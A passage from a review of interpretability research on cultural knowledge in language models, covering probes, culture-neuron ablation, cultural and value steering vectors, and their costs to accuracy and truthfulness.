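A model might represent a culture well and still fail to give that culture's answers. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models of about 1 to 34 billion parameters for this gap. They used mythology because many traditions have the same roles, such as the supreme sky god or the sun god, which let them ask the same question about each tradition. Their dataset has 27 roles in ten traditions, including Greek, Roman, Finnish, Ukrainian, Egyptian and Chinese.

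They tested each model in three ways, and a random guess would be right about 10% of the time in the first two:

| Test | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read "Roman" from the activations for a sentence about Jupiter that doesn't mention Rome | 79% |
| Multiple choice | Pick the Roman sky god from the names that fill this role in the ten traditions | 67% |
| Free answer | Name the Roman sky god | 26% |

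A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, in this case those at the tokens of the god's name, from whichever layer worked best. In every model, the most common result was that the probe identified the tradition but the model failed to give the right name. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures properly but lose the distinction when they put them into words.

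The comparison is indirect because the probe predicts the tradition from a name such as "Jupiter", whereas the model has to produce the name from the tradition. Many people could say that Jupiter is Roman but couldn't name the god who fills a given role in Finnish mythology, and this isn't evidence that they know the name but can't say it. The multiple-choice test also includes the names, so these results are consistent with a model that recognises names better than it recalls them.

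Some of the probe's success also comes from spelling. A classifier that used only the letters in the names was right 60% of the time, and the probe for the smallest Gemma 4 model did no better. The largest Gemma 4 model picked the right name in 95% of the multiple-choice questions, but its probe identified the tradition correctly only 69% of the time, so the probe must have missed information that the model could use.

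The free-answer score may also be too low. The answer key lists Thor as the supreme sky god of Norse mythology, so a model that answered "Odin" would apparently be marked wrong, even though the paper describes Odin as the chief sky god.

Asking questions in two languages gives better evidence that models contain names they don't always produce. Chelombitko and colleagues put each question in five English wordings and five in a language associated with the tradition, such as Finnish or modern Greek. Correctness was much more consistent between wordings in the same language (a correlation of .57) than between languages (.29). Accuracy was 8 points higher when a correct answer in either language counted than in the better language alone. English worked better for Greek and Egyptian gods, while Chinese and Finnish worked better for gods from those traditions.

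Other researchers place the problem in the model's internal representations. Yu (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, studied everyday cultural knowledge with a method later renamed CulTrace. According to Chelombitko and colleagues, it measures how far a model's representations of less-documented cultures are mixed up with those of dominant ones. Yu found less of this bias for low-resource cultures and suggests that the models know little about them. If so, the lower bias doesn't benefit people from those cultures, and steering towards them would have little knowledge to draw on. The same model could lack knowledge of some cultures and poorly retrieve what it knows about others.

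### Removing culture neurons

Two research groups tested removal by setting neurons to zero while the model ran. A neuron here is a single number that the model computes inside a layer. The groups chose their neurons differently and reached different conclusions.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that are active mainly on text from one culture. They collected 85 million tokens of survey statements, proverbs, stories, dialect and other material from six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each neuron, they estimated how often it is active on each culture's text, rescaled the six rates to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

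entropy = −Σ q(m) log q(m)

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly on one culture's tokens. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of the Persian tokens and 2% of the tokens from each of the other cultures. The rescaled rates are 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.96. A neuron that is equally active on all six has an entropy of 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. To separate culture from language, they used the same method on Wikipedia to find language neurons and removed those from the list. On average, 57% of the culture neurons remained, mostly in the upper layers.

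Switching off a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting that culture's text but had little effect on its predictions for the other five cultures. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about three quarters of the drop in performance.

This shows that the neurons matter for predicting text, but the reason may not be cultural. Proverbs, slang and dialect differ from Wikipedia in style as well as in content. A neuron that responds to informal Persian would pass the test even if it had nothing to do with Iranian customs. The researchers measured only perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts the next token, and didn't ask the altered models any questions about the cultures.

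Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, started from questions instead. Their method, CULNIG, scores a neuron by multiplying its activation n by the gradient of the probability P of the right answer:

score = n × ∂P/∂n

This score estimates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. If n is 2 and the gradient is 0.03, the score is 0.06, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about 6 percentage points. Testing millions of neurons one by one would take far too long, but this method scores them all at once.

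They calculated the scores on BLEnD questions about food, work and sport. A neuron might score well because it helps with multiple-choice questions in general, so they subtracted its score on the same answer options with the question deleted. Another might only pass along country names, so they also dropped the neurons that contributed most to answering simple reading questions, such as which of two countries someone had travelled to. Less than 1% of all neurons remained.

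The table compares the effect of switching off these neurons with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, averaged over six models. The last column gives the drop in score as a share of the score above chance, because random guessing scores much higher on some tests than on others.

| Test | Random neurons off | Culture neurons off | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts (BLEnD, topics not used to find the neurons) | 61.6 | 36.1 | 70% |
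| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 74.5 | 56.7 | 36% |
| Etiquette (*NormAd*) | 54.2 | 48.6 | 27% |
| Predicting survey answers (WorldValuesBench) | 61.9 | 59.6 | 19% |
| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 78.2 | 70.7 | 13% |

Removing the culture neurons clearly damages factual knowledge, including knowledge of education, family life and holidays, topics that weren't used to choose the neurons. The evidence is weaker for etiquette and weaker still for values. On the survey questions, the drop was statistically significant in only three of the six models, and Phi-4 and Falcon 3 predicted the answers better without their culture neurons. Even a clear drop would only show that a model had lost knowledge about people's values, because the questions test how well it predicts what most people in a country say.

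The neurons aren't purely cultural either. Llama's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 73% to 52%, a larger drop than for etiquette. Some of this drop is expected, because CommonsenseQA includes questions that draw on cultural knowledge, such as which island country ferrets are popular in.

### A store of facts more than a switch

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to single countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico hurt performance most on questions about Mexico and, on average, second most on questions about Spain. The effects matched the countries less clearly on etiquette questions.

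The top Iranian neuron in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 38% of questions about Iran, and it was also useful for questions about Azerbaijan. A general signal for "answer as an Iranian" should help with most questions about Iran. The top neuron for culture in general helped with 29% of all questions, spread across countries and topics. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold particular concepts and don't act as general signals. This fits the pattern in the table, since losing stored concepts should hurt performance on factual questions most.

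Namazifard and Galke found the neurons mostly in the upper layers, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the shallow to middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues also could not reproduce the earlier result on Gemma 3 12B, a model both groups used. Switching off the neurons that the earlier method selected barely changed the scores on cultural questions.

They suggest that those upper-layer neurons respond to word patterns typical of a culture's text. If so, each group could be right about what it measured, because the upper layers turn meaning into words, and damage there should make text harder to predict without erasing what the model knows. The neurons that affect answers are the relevant ones for improving them. Yamamoto and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma on unrelated language tasks lowered its cultural scores when they updated the modules with the most culture neurons,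 but had little effect when they updated modules with none.

Together with the other studies, this suggests a rough order of events. Models seem to recall cultural facts in the shallow and middle layers. In *The Culture Within*, the country begins to influence how a model handles a stated norm about a third to half of the way through the layers. Veselovsky and colleagues' patching worked later, from just over half to about 70% of the way through. In the mythology study, the right name became a likely next word only in the last eighth of the layers. These experiments used different models and questions, so the order is more reliable than the exact depths.

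### Adding a direction

The best evidence that adding a cultural direction changes a model's output comes from steering experiments. Veselovsky and colleagues' vectors made a model choose more local answers, and Khanuja and colleagues' vectors made a model's stories more recognisably local.

Chelombitko and colleagues made a more drastic change by replacing a model's activations on one prompt with those from a prompt about the same role in a different tradition. They did this one layer at a time to see whether the model would switch to the other tradition's god. At the best layer, it preferred the other god in 40% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. That layer was typically almost nine tenths of the way through the network. By then, the activations may already contain the beginning of the god's name, so the swap could carry over the answer rather than anything about the culture, as happened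 when Veselovsky and colleagues copied activations at very late layers.

*The Culture Within* gives a reason to be careful about going from reading a feature in a model's activations to adding it to them. The study gave models false claims about a country's customs and looked for sparse autoencoder features that predicted whether a model would accept the claim. In Qwen, one feature predicted this well. When one answer rejected the false claim and another accepted it, the feature was higher for the rejection at least 83% of the time, compared with about 91% for a classifier that used the whole activation.

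Controlling the model with the feature hardly worked:

| Change to the feature | Answers that rejected the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Switched off | 46.2% |
| Switched on | 49.5% |
| Switched on at three times the strength | 49.5% |
| Random feature switched on | 46.0% |

The changes did affect the output, altering the wording of at least 83% of the answers. The feature seems to reflect a decision that many other directions produce together.

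This result shows that a direction can predict an answer well and still do little to change it, so finding a "Turkish" feature doesn't guarantee that it will steer the model. It doesn't refute cultural steering, because the feature was about how Qwen responds to a false claim, not about a country. The researchers also changed one feature at a time, whereas Khanuja and colleagues combined many features across all layers.

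### What a false norm does to cultural knowledge

The false claims were part of a larger experiment on whether models use the cultural knowledge they have. In Sweden, for example, it isn't impolite to decline a second helping of food. Llama answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country, but when the prompt also included the false claim that declining is impolite, Llama repeated it as a fact about Sweden.

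Across the whole benchmark, a false norm lowered the share of answers that matched the documented custom by 41 percentage points in Llama, 47 in Gemma and 32 in Qwen. Llama and Gemma fell below 18%, lower than when they were given neither the country nor any norm.

To find out whether the false norm had erased the models' knowledge or only overridden it, the researchers left the norm in the prompt but stopped attention from carrying information from it to anything after the user's message.

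| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| Country and false norm | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Same prompt, norm blocked in all layers | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Same prompt, norm blocked in a few middle layers | 47.0% | 59.0% |

With the norm blocked, the models gave almost the same answers as when they were given only the country. Accuracy recovered mainly on questions they had answered correctly when given only the country. On those questions, blocking the norm raised accuracy from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma. On questions they had got wrong with only the country, the gains were 7 points in Llama and 19 in Gemma. Qwen's architecture doesn't allow this kind of blocking, but overwriting the activations of the norm's tokens early on had a similar effect.

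This is good causal evidence that knowledge can be present and not used. It also shows that we may learn little about a model's behaviour from a representation we can read. Llama's map of the 75 countries was nearly the same with the false norm as without it (a correlation of .96), although its answers had mostly changed.

The models' answers seem to depend more on how the prompt presents a norm than on whether the norm fits the country. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the documented custom, with the false norm worded identically each time.

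| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Stated without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Llama and Gemma even rejected false norms about 10 points less often when the prompt named the country. Naming the country apparently makes the models more likely to accept any claim about local customs, whether true or false. For example, Gemma called the true claim that people point with their chins a trick question, but accepted it when the prompt mentioned Samoa. A steering vector that imitates naming the country could also make a model more likely to accept false statements about the place, such as errors in a travel guide that a search tool has retrieved.

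Fine-tuning on correct answers for each country improved the models' ordinary answers, but they still rejected only 4% to 15% of false norms. When the training data also included false norms with corrections, they rejected 85% to 93%, even for countries left out of the training. But they also followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before any fine-tuning. The models had learned a way of treating claims in the prompt, which a vector for a single country would not provide.

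### How far each claim holds

Studies have established that models' activations distinguish between countries, that different models arrange countries similarly, and that the default to an American perspective is detectable in the activations before a model generates any text. The link between these activations and cultural values is real but weak, and the wording of the scenarios may explain some of it.

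Experiments have established that switching off certain neurons can remove factual knowledge about cultures. With under 1% of their neurons switched off, the models lost 70% of their advantage over guessing on BLEnD and 36% on CulturalBench. The effect on etiquette is smaller and harder to tie to particular countries. The effect on values is inconsistent, and the tests for it measure only the models' predictions about other people's values.

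Adding vectors has been shown to work in a narrower sense. It can make some models choose more local facts and write more recognisably local stories, but the effect varies across countries. On questions with a correct answer, it usually works less well than naming the country in the prompt. The vectors seem to act as a cue that helps the model pick from facts it has stored separately, rather than as a separate control for each culture. Such a cue could work well for questions about pumpkins and drinks without changing what the model treats as right or important.

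## Do steering vectors move values or only facts and answer choices?

Researchers have mostly tested cultural steering on things other than values. Veselovsky and colleagues asked about names, cities, food and customs, Han and colleagues asked about everyday life, and Khanuja and colleagues had judges compare stories. A model could do well on all of these tests and still give the same advice about divorce as it did before steering. Results have been weaker on tests closer to values. Steering helped only a little on Dao-Sy and colleagues' moral dilemmas, and switching off culture neurons had an inconsistent effect on predictions of survey answers.

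In the most direct test, Dang and colleagues built vectors for the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map and measured where those vectors moved a model.

### Dilemmas in place of survey questions

The researchers started from the ten World Values Survey (WVS) questions that determine a country's place on the map. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn these into dilemmas about family, work and the law, and kept 600, 200 for each setting. They used half to build the vectors and half to test them. Each dilemma has two options from opposite ends of one axis, randomly labelled A and B. The score is the probability the model gives to the secular-rational or self-expression option. If the logit for that option's letter is one point higher than the other letter's, the probability is 0.73.

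Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the 300 test dilemmas, and a majority of the three approved 296 as relevant, neutral and realistic. In a harder check, Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people both the survey questions and the dilemmas to see whether their survey answers predicted their choices. For six of the ten questions, answers had a statistically significant relationship with choices in the matching dilemmas.

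One of those six, trust, had a negative correlation (−0.30), so people who expressed more trust chose the trusting option less often. On the traditional versus secular-rational axis, the dilemmas matched the survey fairly well for the importance of God (0.65), respect for authority (0.58) and children's independence (0.41). On the survival versus self-expression axis, only homosexuality had a clear positive correlation (0.57). The dilemmas about happiness, petitions and economic security showed no reliable link to the survey answers. The sample is small and from one country, but the results suggest that a shift on the survival versus self-expression axis is harder to interpret as a change in values.

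### Vectors that contain no country

Dang and colleagues made each vector by averaging the differences in activations between the two options in each training dilemma. Since the texts name no country, the vector can't work by triggering the model's factual knowledge of Vietnam, as a vector made from "I live in Vietnam" could.

The vector also can't specify Vietnam's position on the cultural map. That information comes from the steering strength α, which the researchers chose separately for each country using its survey position. In what they call hybrid steering, it also comes from a prompt describing a fictional person, such as Aarav from India, who gives roughly his country's average answer to each of the ten questions. One hybrid adds the ordinary vector to the prompted model, and another recomputes the vector with the prompt in place.

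The tests covered Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The table gives the distance from the human position on the map, averaged over the four countries. The last row shows the first kind of hybrid.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.15 | 3.11 | 3.19 |
| Prompt naming the country | 2.24 | 2.98 | 3.04 |
| Prompt with the survey profile | 2.04 | 2.70 | 1.99 |
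| Survey profile and vector | 1.59 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

Naming the country barely helped these small models. Adding the vector to the profile helped all three on average, Qwen the most. But Gemma was closer to Denmark with the profile alone (1.19) than with the vector added (1.63), and the same was true for Vietnam (1.18 against 1.67).

The hybrid is a weak test of whether a vector supplies values, because the prompt already states the person's answers to the questions behind the dilemmas. The vector may mostly make the model act on those answers. Some of the answers also look wrong. The profiles describe the average Dane as "Not very happy" and the average Mexican as "Not at all happy", although both countries usually report high happiness in surveys. Someone may have read the happiness scale backwards.

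### Movement along the wrong axis

A vector for one axis should leave the other alone. Dang and colleagues measure how far it falls short of this with the entanglement ratio:

E = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the intended axis|

If a vector moves a model by 0.50 on the intended axis and 0.36 on the other, E is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72. E would be 0 if the vector moved the model only on the intended axis, and 1 if it moved the model equally far on both.

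| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector alone | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Llama improved most with hybrid steering, but its ratio with that method varied widely (standard deviation 0.19), and it didn't improve at all on workplace dilemmas. What counts as a mistake is also less clear in hybrid steering, because a description of the average Indian calls for a change on both axes.

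These averages hide some extreme cases. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reports that on legal dilemmas, steering Gemma along the survival versus self-expression axis moved it by 1.0 on that axis and 2.3 on the other, a ratio of 2.3. On the intended axis, Qwen moved by 0.15 in one direction on workplace dilemmas and 0.22 in the other on legal ones. Its overall shift was therefore almost zero, and dividing by it would give an enormous ratio with little meaning.

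Entanglement matters less when a country differs from the model's default in the same direction on both axes. The three models were strongly secular and self-expressive by default, so a single shift towards tradition and survival could bring them closer to India. Steering towards Denmark was harder. In all three settings, hybrid steering moved Gemma closer to Denmark on the traditional versus secular-rational axis but further away on the survival versus self-expression axis.

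### How much of this human values could explain

Dang and Masud argue that entanglement is a sign of accuracy, because human values on the two axes are also correlated across countries (0.474). According to Inglehart's theory of modernisation, economic development tends to make societies both more secular and more self-expressive. Dang and Masud suggest that the models have learned this pattern and represent "Modernity" as a single feature. In the later paper, Dang and colleagues also argue that the coupling mirrors a real dependency between human values, but they note that it limits control over a single axis.

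The human correlation roughly predicts how much spillover to expect. On standardised axes, a country one unit higher on one axis is, on average, 0.474 units higher on the other, so a shift of 0.50 should bring a spillover of about 0.24. The ratio of 0.72 implies 0.36 instead. For the three models steered with vectors alone, the correlation would account for 59% to 66% of the spillover. Only Llama's hybrid ratio of 0.53 is close to the predicted 0.474.

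This calculation assumes that countries are equally spread out on both axes. In general,

expected ratio = r × (spread on the other axis / spread on the intended axis)

If the published ratios average over both steering vectors, they are unlikely to be explained by countries varying more on one axis than the other. If countries varied 1.5 times as much on the traditional axis as on the self-expression axis, steering along the self-expression axis should give a ratio of 0.71, which would explain nearly all of the published effect. Steering along the traditional axis should give only 0.32, however, bringing the average down to 0.51. This calculation assumes that steering a model resembles moving from one typical country to another, which nobody has shown.

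A single "Modernity" feature would also miss countries that depart from the overall trend, because it could move a model along only one diagonal. A correlation of 0.474 means that position on one axis accounts for only 22% of the variation between countries on the other. Japan is much more secular than its position on the self-expression axis would suggest, and many Latin American countries are more traditional than theirs would suggest.

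Some of the spillover may also come from the scoring. Dang and colleagues convert the ten average answers into map coordinates using a factor analysis, which normally gives each question some weight on both axes. A vector that changed only the answers about homosexuality could therefore move the model along both axes. Reporting the shift for each of the ten questions would show how much of the entanglement comes from the model rather than the scoring.

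### Do value vectors fit a theory of values?

Psychologists have a more detailed account of which values go together. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors for 20 values form the same pattern. If the values are evenly spaced, they are 18 degrees apart, and the theory predicts

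similarity = cos(18° × number of steps apart)

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposites −1.

For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues took 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one neutral answer. They built the 20 vectors, subtracted their average from each, and compared the similarities of all 190 pairs with the theory's predictions. The table gives the rank correlations for Qwen3.5 9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

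| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Averaged vector (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Averaged vector from sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Trained vector (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The averaged vectors clearly follow part of the theory's pattern, more closely in larger models of the same family. The trained vectors made the model choose the target answer about as often as the averaged ones did, but the similarities between them had no reliable relationship with the theory's pattern. A vector can therefore succeed on a two-option test without relating the value to other values as the theory predicts. This is a reason for caution about *YaPO*, which trains cultural vectors with the same kind of objective as BiPO, although Abootorabi and colleagues did not test YaPO.

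They also steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. With averaged vectors, compatible values tended to rise and opposed ones to fall, after adjusting for differences in vector strength and in how easily each value moves. Trained vectors showed almost no such pattern. So a good value vector should produce some spillover. Schwartz's theory predicts which values should move and in which direction, so it is a stricter check than a single correlation between two axes.

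The match is still far from complete, especially in the instruction-tuned models that most people use. Part of the match may come from the data, because the source labels many arguments with several values, and values that share examples tend to have similar vectors. When Abootorabi and colleagues prioritized examples with a single label, the correlations fell, but the difference between averaged and trained vectors remained.

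The study supports the claim that vectors can carry information about values, but it didn't test whether they can give a model a particular country's priorities. In Schwartz's theory, the circle is much the same in every culture, and cultures differ in which values they rank highest. A model could therefore reproduce the circle perfectly and still put self-direction above tradition for every user.

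### Reading a value choice before the model makes it

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, looked for values in the activations of four open models. Their benchmark has 224 dilemmas on the axes sacred versus secular and obedient versus emancipative, which are close to those of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Using 60 dilemmas per axis, they trained probes to predict from a model's activations which end of the axis it would choose. They compared the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing the model's more common choice.

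| Model | Obedient–emancipative: probe (baseline) | Sacred–secular: probe (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.7% (90.0%) | 93.3% (63.3%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% (51.7%) | 71.7% (55.0%) |
| A-vibe | 78.3% (55.0%) | 71.7% (51.7%) |
| T-lite | 95.0% (63.3%) | 93.3% (53.3%) |

The probe with the highest accuracy, Gemma's, is the least impressive, because Gemma chose the emancipative option so often that always guessing that option would have got only four fewer dilemmas right. The probe for T-lite, a Russian model, beat a constant guess by 24 dilemmas on the sacred–secular axis. All these figures may be a little high, because Didenko and colleagues picked the best layer using the same data they report results on.

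A more serious problem is that the order of the options never changed. In the 141 dilemmas where an automatic check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second 129 times. A probe that detected only that the model was about to choose the second option would therefore look very much like a probe for secular or emancipative values.

The steering results have the same problem. Adding the probed direction reversed between 50% and 100% of the models' choices, but in three of the four models it worked best at or very near the first layer, before the model had done much to interpret the dilemma. This is easier to explain as a push towards the second option than as a change in values. Didenko and colleagues set aside 40 control dilemmas but didn't examine the activations for them, so they couldn't check whether the direction was specific to values.

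### What happens when the letters change

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the meaning of an answer from its label. They used NormBank, a collection of situations in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected.

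They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters meant. Suppose a vector should move a model from "taboo" towards "expected", and the new labels are A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The vector should now favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C, the old label for "expected", if it encodes the letter.

The table gives the average change in log-odds across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

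| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the intended meaning | Shift towards the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

With the original labels, steering multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 100. With the five new sets of labels, the average shift towards the intended meaning was 0.29 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and is only 6% of the shift measured with the original labels.

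That figure slightly understates the effect of meaning, because with new labels the push towards the old letter often opposes the push towards the intended meaning. Across all six sets of labels, each meaning appears equally often with each letter, so any constant preference for a letter cancels out. The average shift is 1.02 towards the intended meaning, or 22% of the original effect, and 3.60 towards the old letter. These add up to 4.62, almost the same as the original 4.63, so it seems reasonable to treat the effect as roughly one fifth meaning and four fifths letter.

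Whether steering follows an answer's meaning or its letter depends on the model and the task. A larger test also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In that test, Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter, while the other three models followed the letter more. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors on average followed the meaning more than the letter for all five new sets of labels.

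The effect of the NormBank vectors also depended on the layer. Halfway through the model, they shifted answers more by meaning than by letter, but in later layers the letter had more influence. When Gao and colleagues built the vector from the end of the situation, before the model had seen the options, the push towards the letter almost disappeared. The shift towards the intended meaning was also very small, so removing the letter effect did not reveal a strong value vector.

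Building a vector with each of the six sets of labels and averaging them was a partial remedy. It reduced the letters' influence in all four models. It also cut the shift with the original labels from 4.62 to 1.26, while the effect on answers written as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

### Could this explain the cultural results?

Gao and colleagues tested social norms and did not test Dang and colleagues' vectors, so the 6% and 22% are not estimates for those vectors. There is good reason to expect those vectors to do better, because Dang and colleagues built them from the wording of the options, assigned the answer letters at random, and steered at layers about 30% to 53% of the way through the model, where letters had less influence in the NormBank test.

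Randomly assigning letters to the options can mislead in a different way, however. Suppose a model picks the secular option with a probability of 0.9, and a vector makes it answer A to every question. Since A stands for the secular option only half the time, the average falls to about 0.5. The same would happen on the other axis. The model would appear to have become more traditional and more survival-minded, with a high entanglement ratio, when its answers had only stopped depending on the content of the options.

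Dang and colleagues found that a negative α reversed the shift, which counts against this explanation, because answering B to everything would also move the average to 0.5. They define the vector as self-expression minus survival, so adding it should move a model towards self-expression, but it moved Llama towards survival in all three settings. A reversed sign in the code could account for this. Publishing the results for each dilemma with the options in both orders would show whether the vectors change answers according to what the options mean.

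Veselovsky and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their answer options had no letters. Their results are therefore better evidence that steering can change the content of an answer, but that content was mostly factual.

### What a clean transfer of values would have to show

So far, steering vectors have changed which of two prepared options a small model prefers on questions about values. To show that a vector gives a model Vietnamese values, researchers would need to test the same vector with the options swapped, with different labels and with answers in words. The shift would have to persist in every test and be clearly larger than the effect of a random vector of the same length.

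They would also have to separate the model's values from its beliefs about other people. Researchers could ask a steered model to advise a family on whether an adult child should move out, then to estimate how many Danes would approve. Steering toward Vietnamese values should change the advice but not the estimate for Denmark. If both changed, the vector might have distorted the model's knowledge or pushed all its answers in one direction. None of these studies made that comparison.

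Multiple-choice tests can't replace tests of written advice. When Gao and colleagues tested existing vectors on two Llama 2 models, a refusal vector strongly raised the score for refusing in multiple-choice questions but didn't make the models refuse more in written answers. A vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, showed the opposite pattern. *STONIC*, an earlier study that Didenko and colleagues review, compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with how they completed everyday situations, and found a median correlation of 0.04.

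If a steering vector moves a model's values, the change should also appear when the model acts for someone. Across the 20 models in the main *GYROval* test, the models favoured the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging another person's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. Differences between the dilemmas may explain some of this gap. Even so, a vector tested only on judgments might barely change the model's decisions as an agent.

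People with traditional values don't choose the traditional option in every situation. In the NormBank test, steering made the models slightly worse at identifying which of two contexts made a behaviour more acceptable. A convincing Vietnamese vector would have to make a model's choices vary from one dilemma to the next as Vietnamese people's do, as well as match their average position on the map.

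## Effects on capability, truthfulness, diversity and safety

A steering vector acts on everything the model writes while it is active. A Turkish vector added to improve answers about food is still active when a pupil asks about photosynthesis. The same is true of adapters, merged weights and a cultural prompt that stays in place for a whole conversation. Whether any of these methods is worth using depends partly on how it affects the answers that shouldn't change.

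### Knowledge and truthfulness

Veselovsky and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They added each country's vector at layer 25 with a strength of 2.

| Vector | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Bangladesh | 65.0% | 53.7% |
| France | 64.6% | 54.8% |
| Russia | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| Turkey | 66.2% | 55.6% |
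| United States | 65.2% | 57.3% |

The losses were about 2 to 4 points on MMLU and 8 to 11 on TruthfulQA, all larger than the margin of error. The TruthfulQA losses varied widely by category. Averaged over the five vectors, accuracy fell from 75% to 22% on misinformation, from 75% to 45% on the paranormal and from 57% to 37% on fiction. Accuracy on superstitions, stereotypes and religion also fell by more than 10 points each. Health fell by less than 1 point, and misquotations rose by 9. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the vectors disturb the model's American default, which might matter more for questions tied to culture than for those about medicine or economics. They also warn that many categories are small, and misinformation has only 12 questions.

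The harm was probably more widespread than these examples suggest. An average loss of 9.9 points on 797 questions means about 79 fewer correct answers. The paper gives results for only 13 of the 38 categories. Those 13 contain 408 questions and account for about 40 of the lost answers, so the other 389 questions must account for about 39, an average loss of 10 points.

The American vector's results also suggest that culture is only part of the explanation. If the model already leans towards American answers, an American vector should disrupt it less. But it lowered the MMLU score by 3.7 points, more than the Russian and Turkish vectors did, and its loss on TruthfulQA was three quarters of the average for the other four. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that any vector adds some noise at this strength, but they don't report results for a random vector of the same length, which would have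 tested this. They also don't report scores with "I live in Turkey" in the prompt, so their results don't show whether prompting would reduce scores less.

Dang and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU that separates culturally sensitive questions from the rest. The table gives average accuracy over the prompts and vectors for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

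| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.5% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| Prompt naming the country | 58.7% | 71.8% | 59.3% |
| Prompt with the survey profile | 59.8% | 71.9% | 56.2% |
| Vector | 56.1% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
| Survey profile and vector | 57.5% | 70.0% | 53.6% |
| Survey profile and vector built with that prompt | 56.7% | 70.4% | 53.0% |

Gemma's accuracy fell about as much with the detailed prompt (4.6 points) as with the vector (4.4), and almost 8 points with the more damaging combination. So prompting can also reduce accuracy on academic questions, perhaps because a model told to be Aarav from India answers a chemistry question as Aarav might. For Llama and Qwen, the vector reduced accuracy more than either prompt did. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so changes of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance.

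A large shift in values didn't require a large loss of knowledge. The survey profile and vector together moved Qwen most of the way to the human positions on the cultural map and lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. Gemma lost more than twice as much accuracy and ended much further from the human positions. Dang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Separate scores for the culturally sensitive questions would show whether the models had lost factual knowledge or had started answering from another country's perspective.

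*YaPO* reports much smaller losses. Gemma 2 2B scored 57.6% on MMLU without steering and at least 56.8% with every vector reported for Spanish- and Arabic-speaking countries. The averaged vectors lowered the score by about half a point, and the trained dense vectors lowered it by almost nothing. But this test used vectors made for multiple-choice questions, and averaged vectors did much worse on written answers, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model can still write well.

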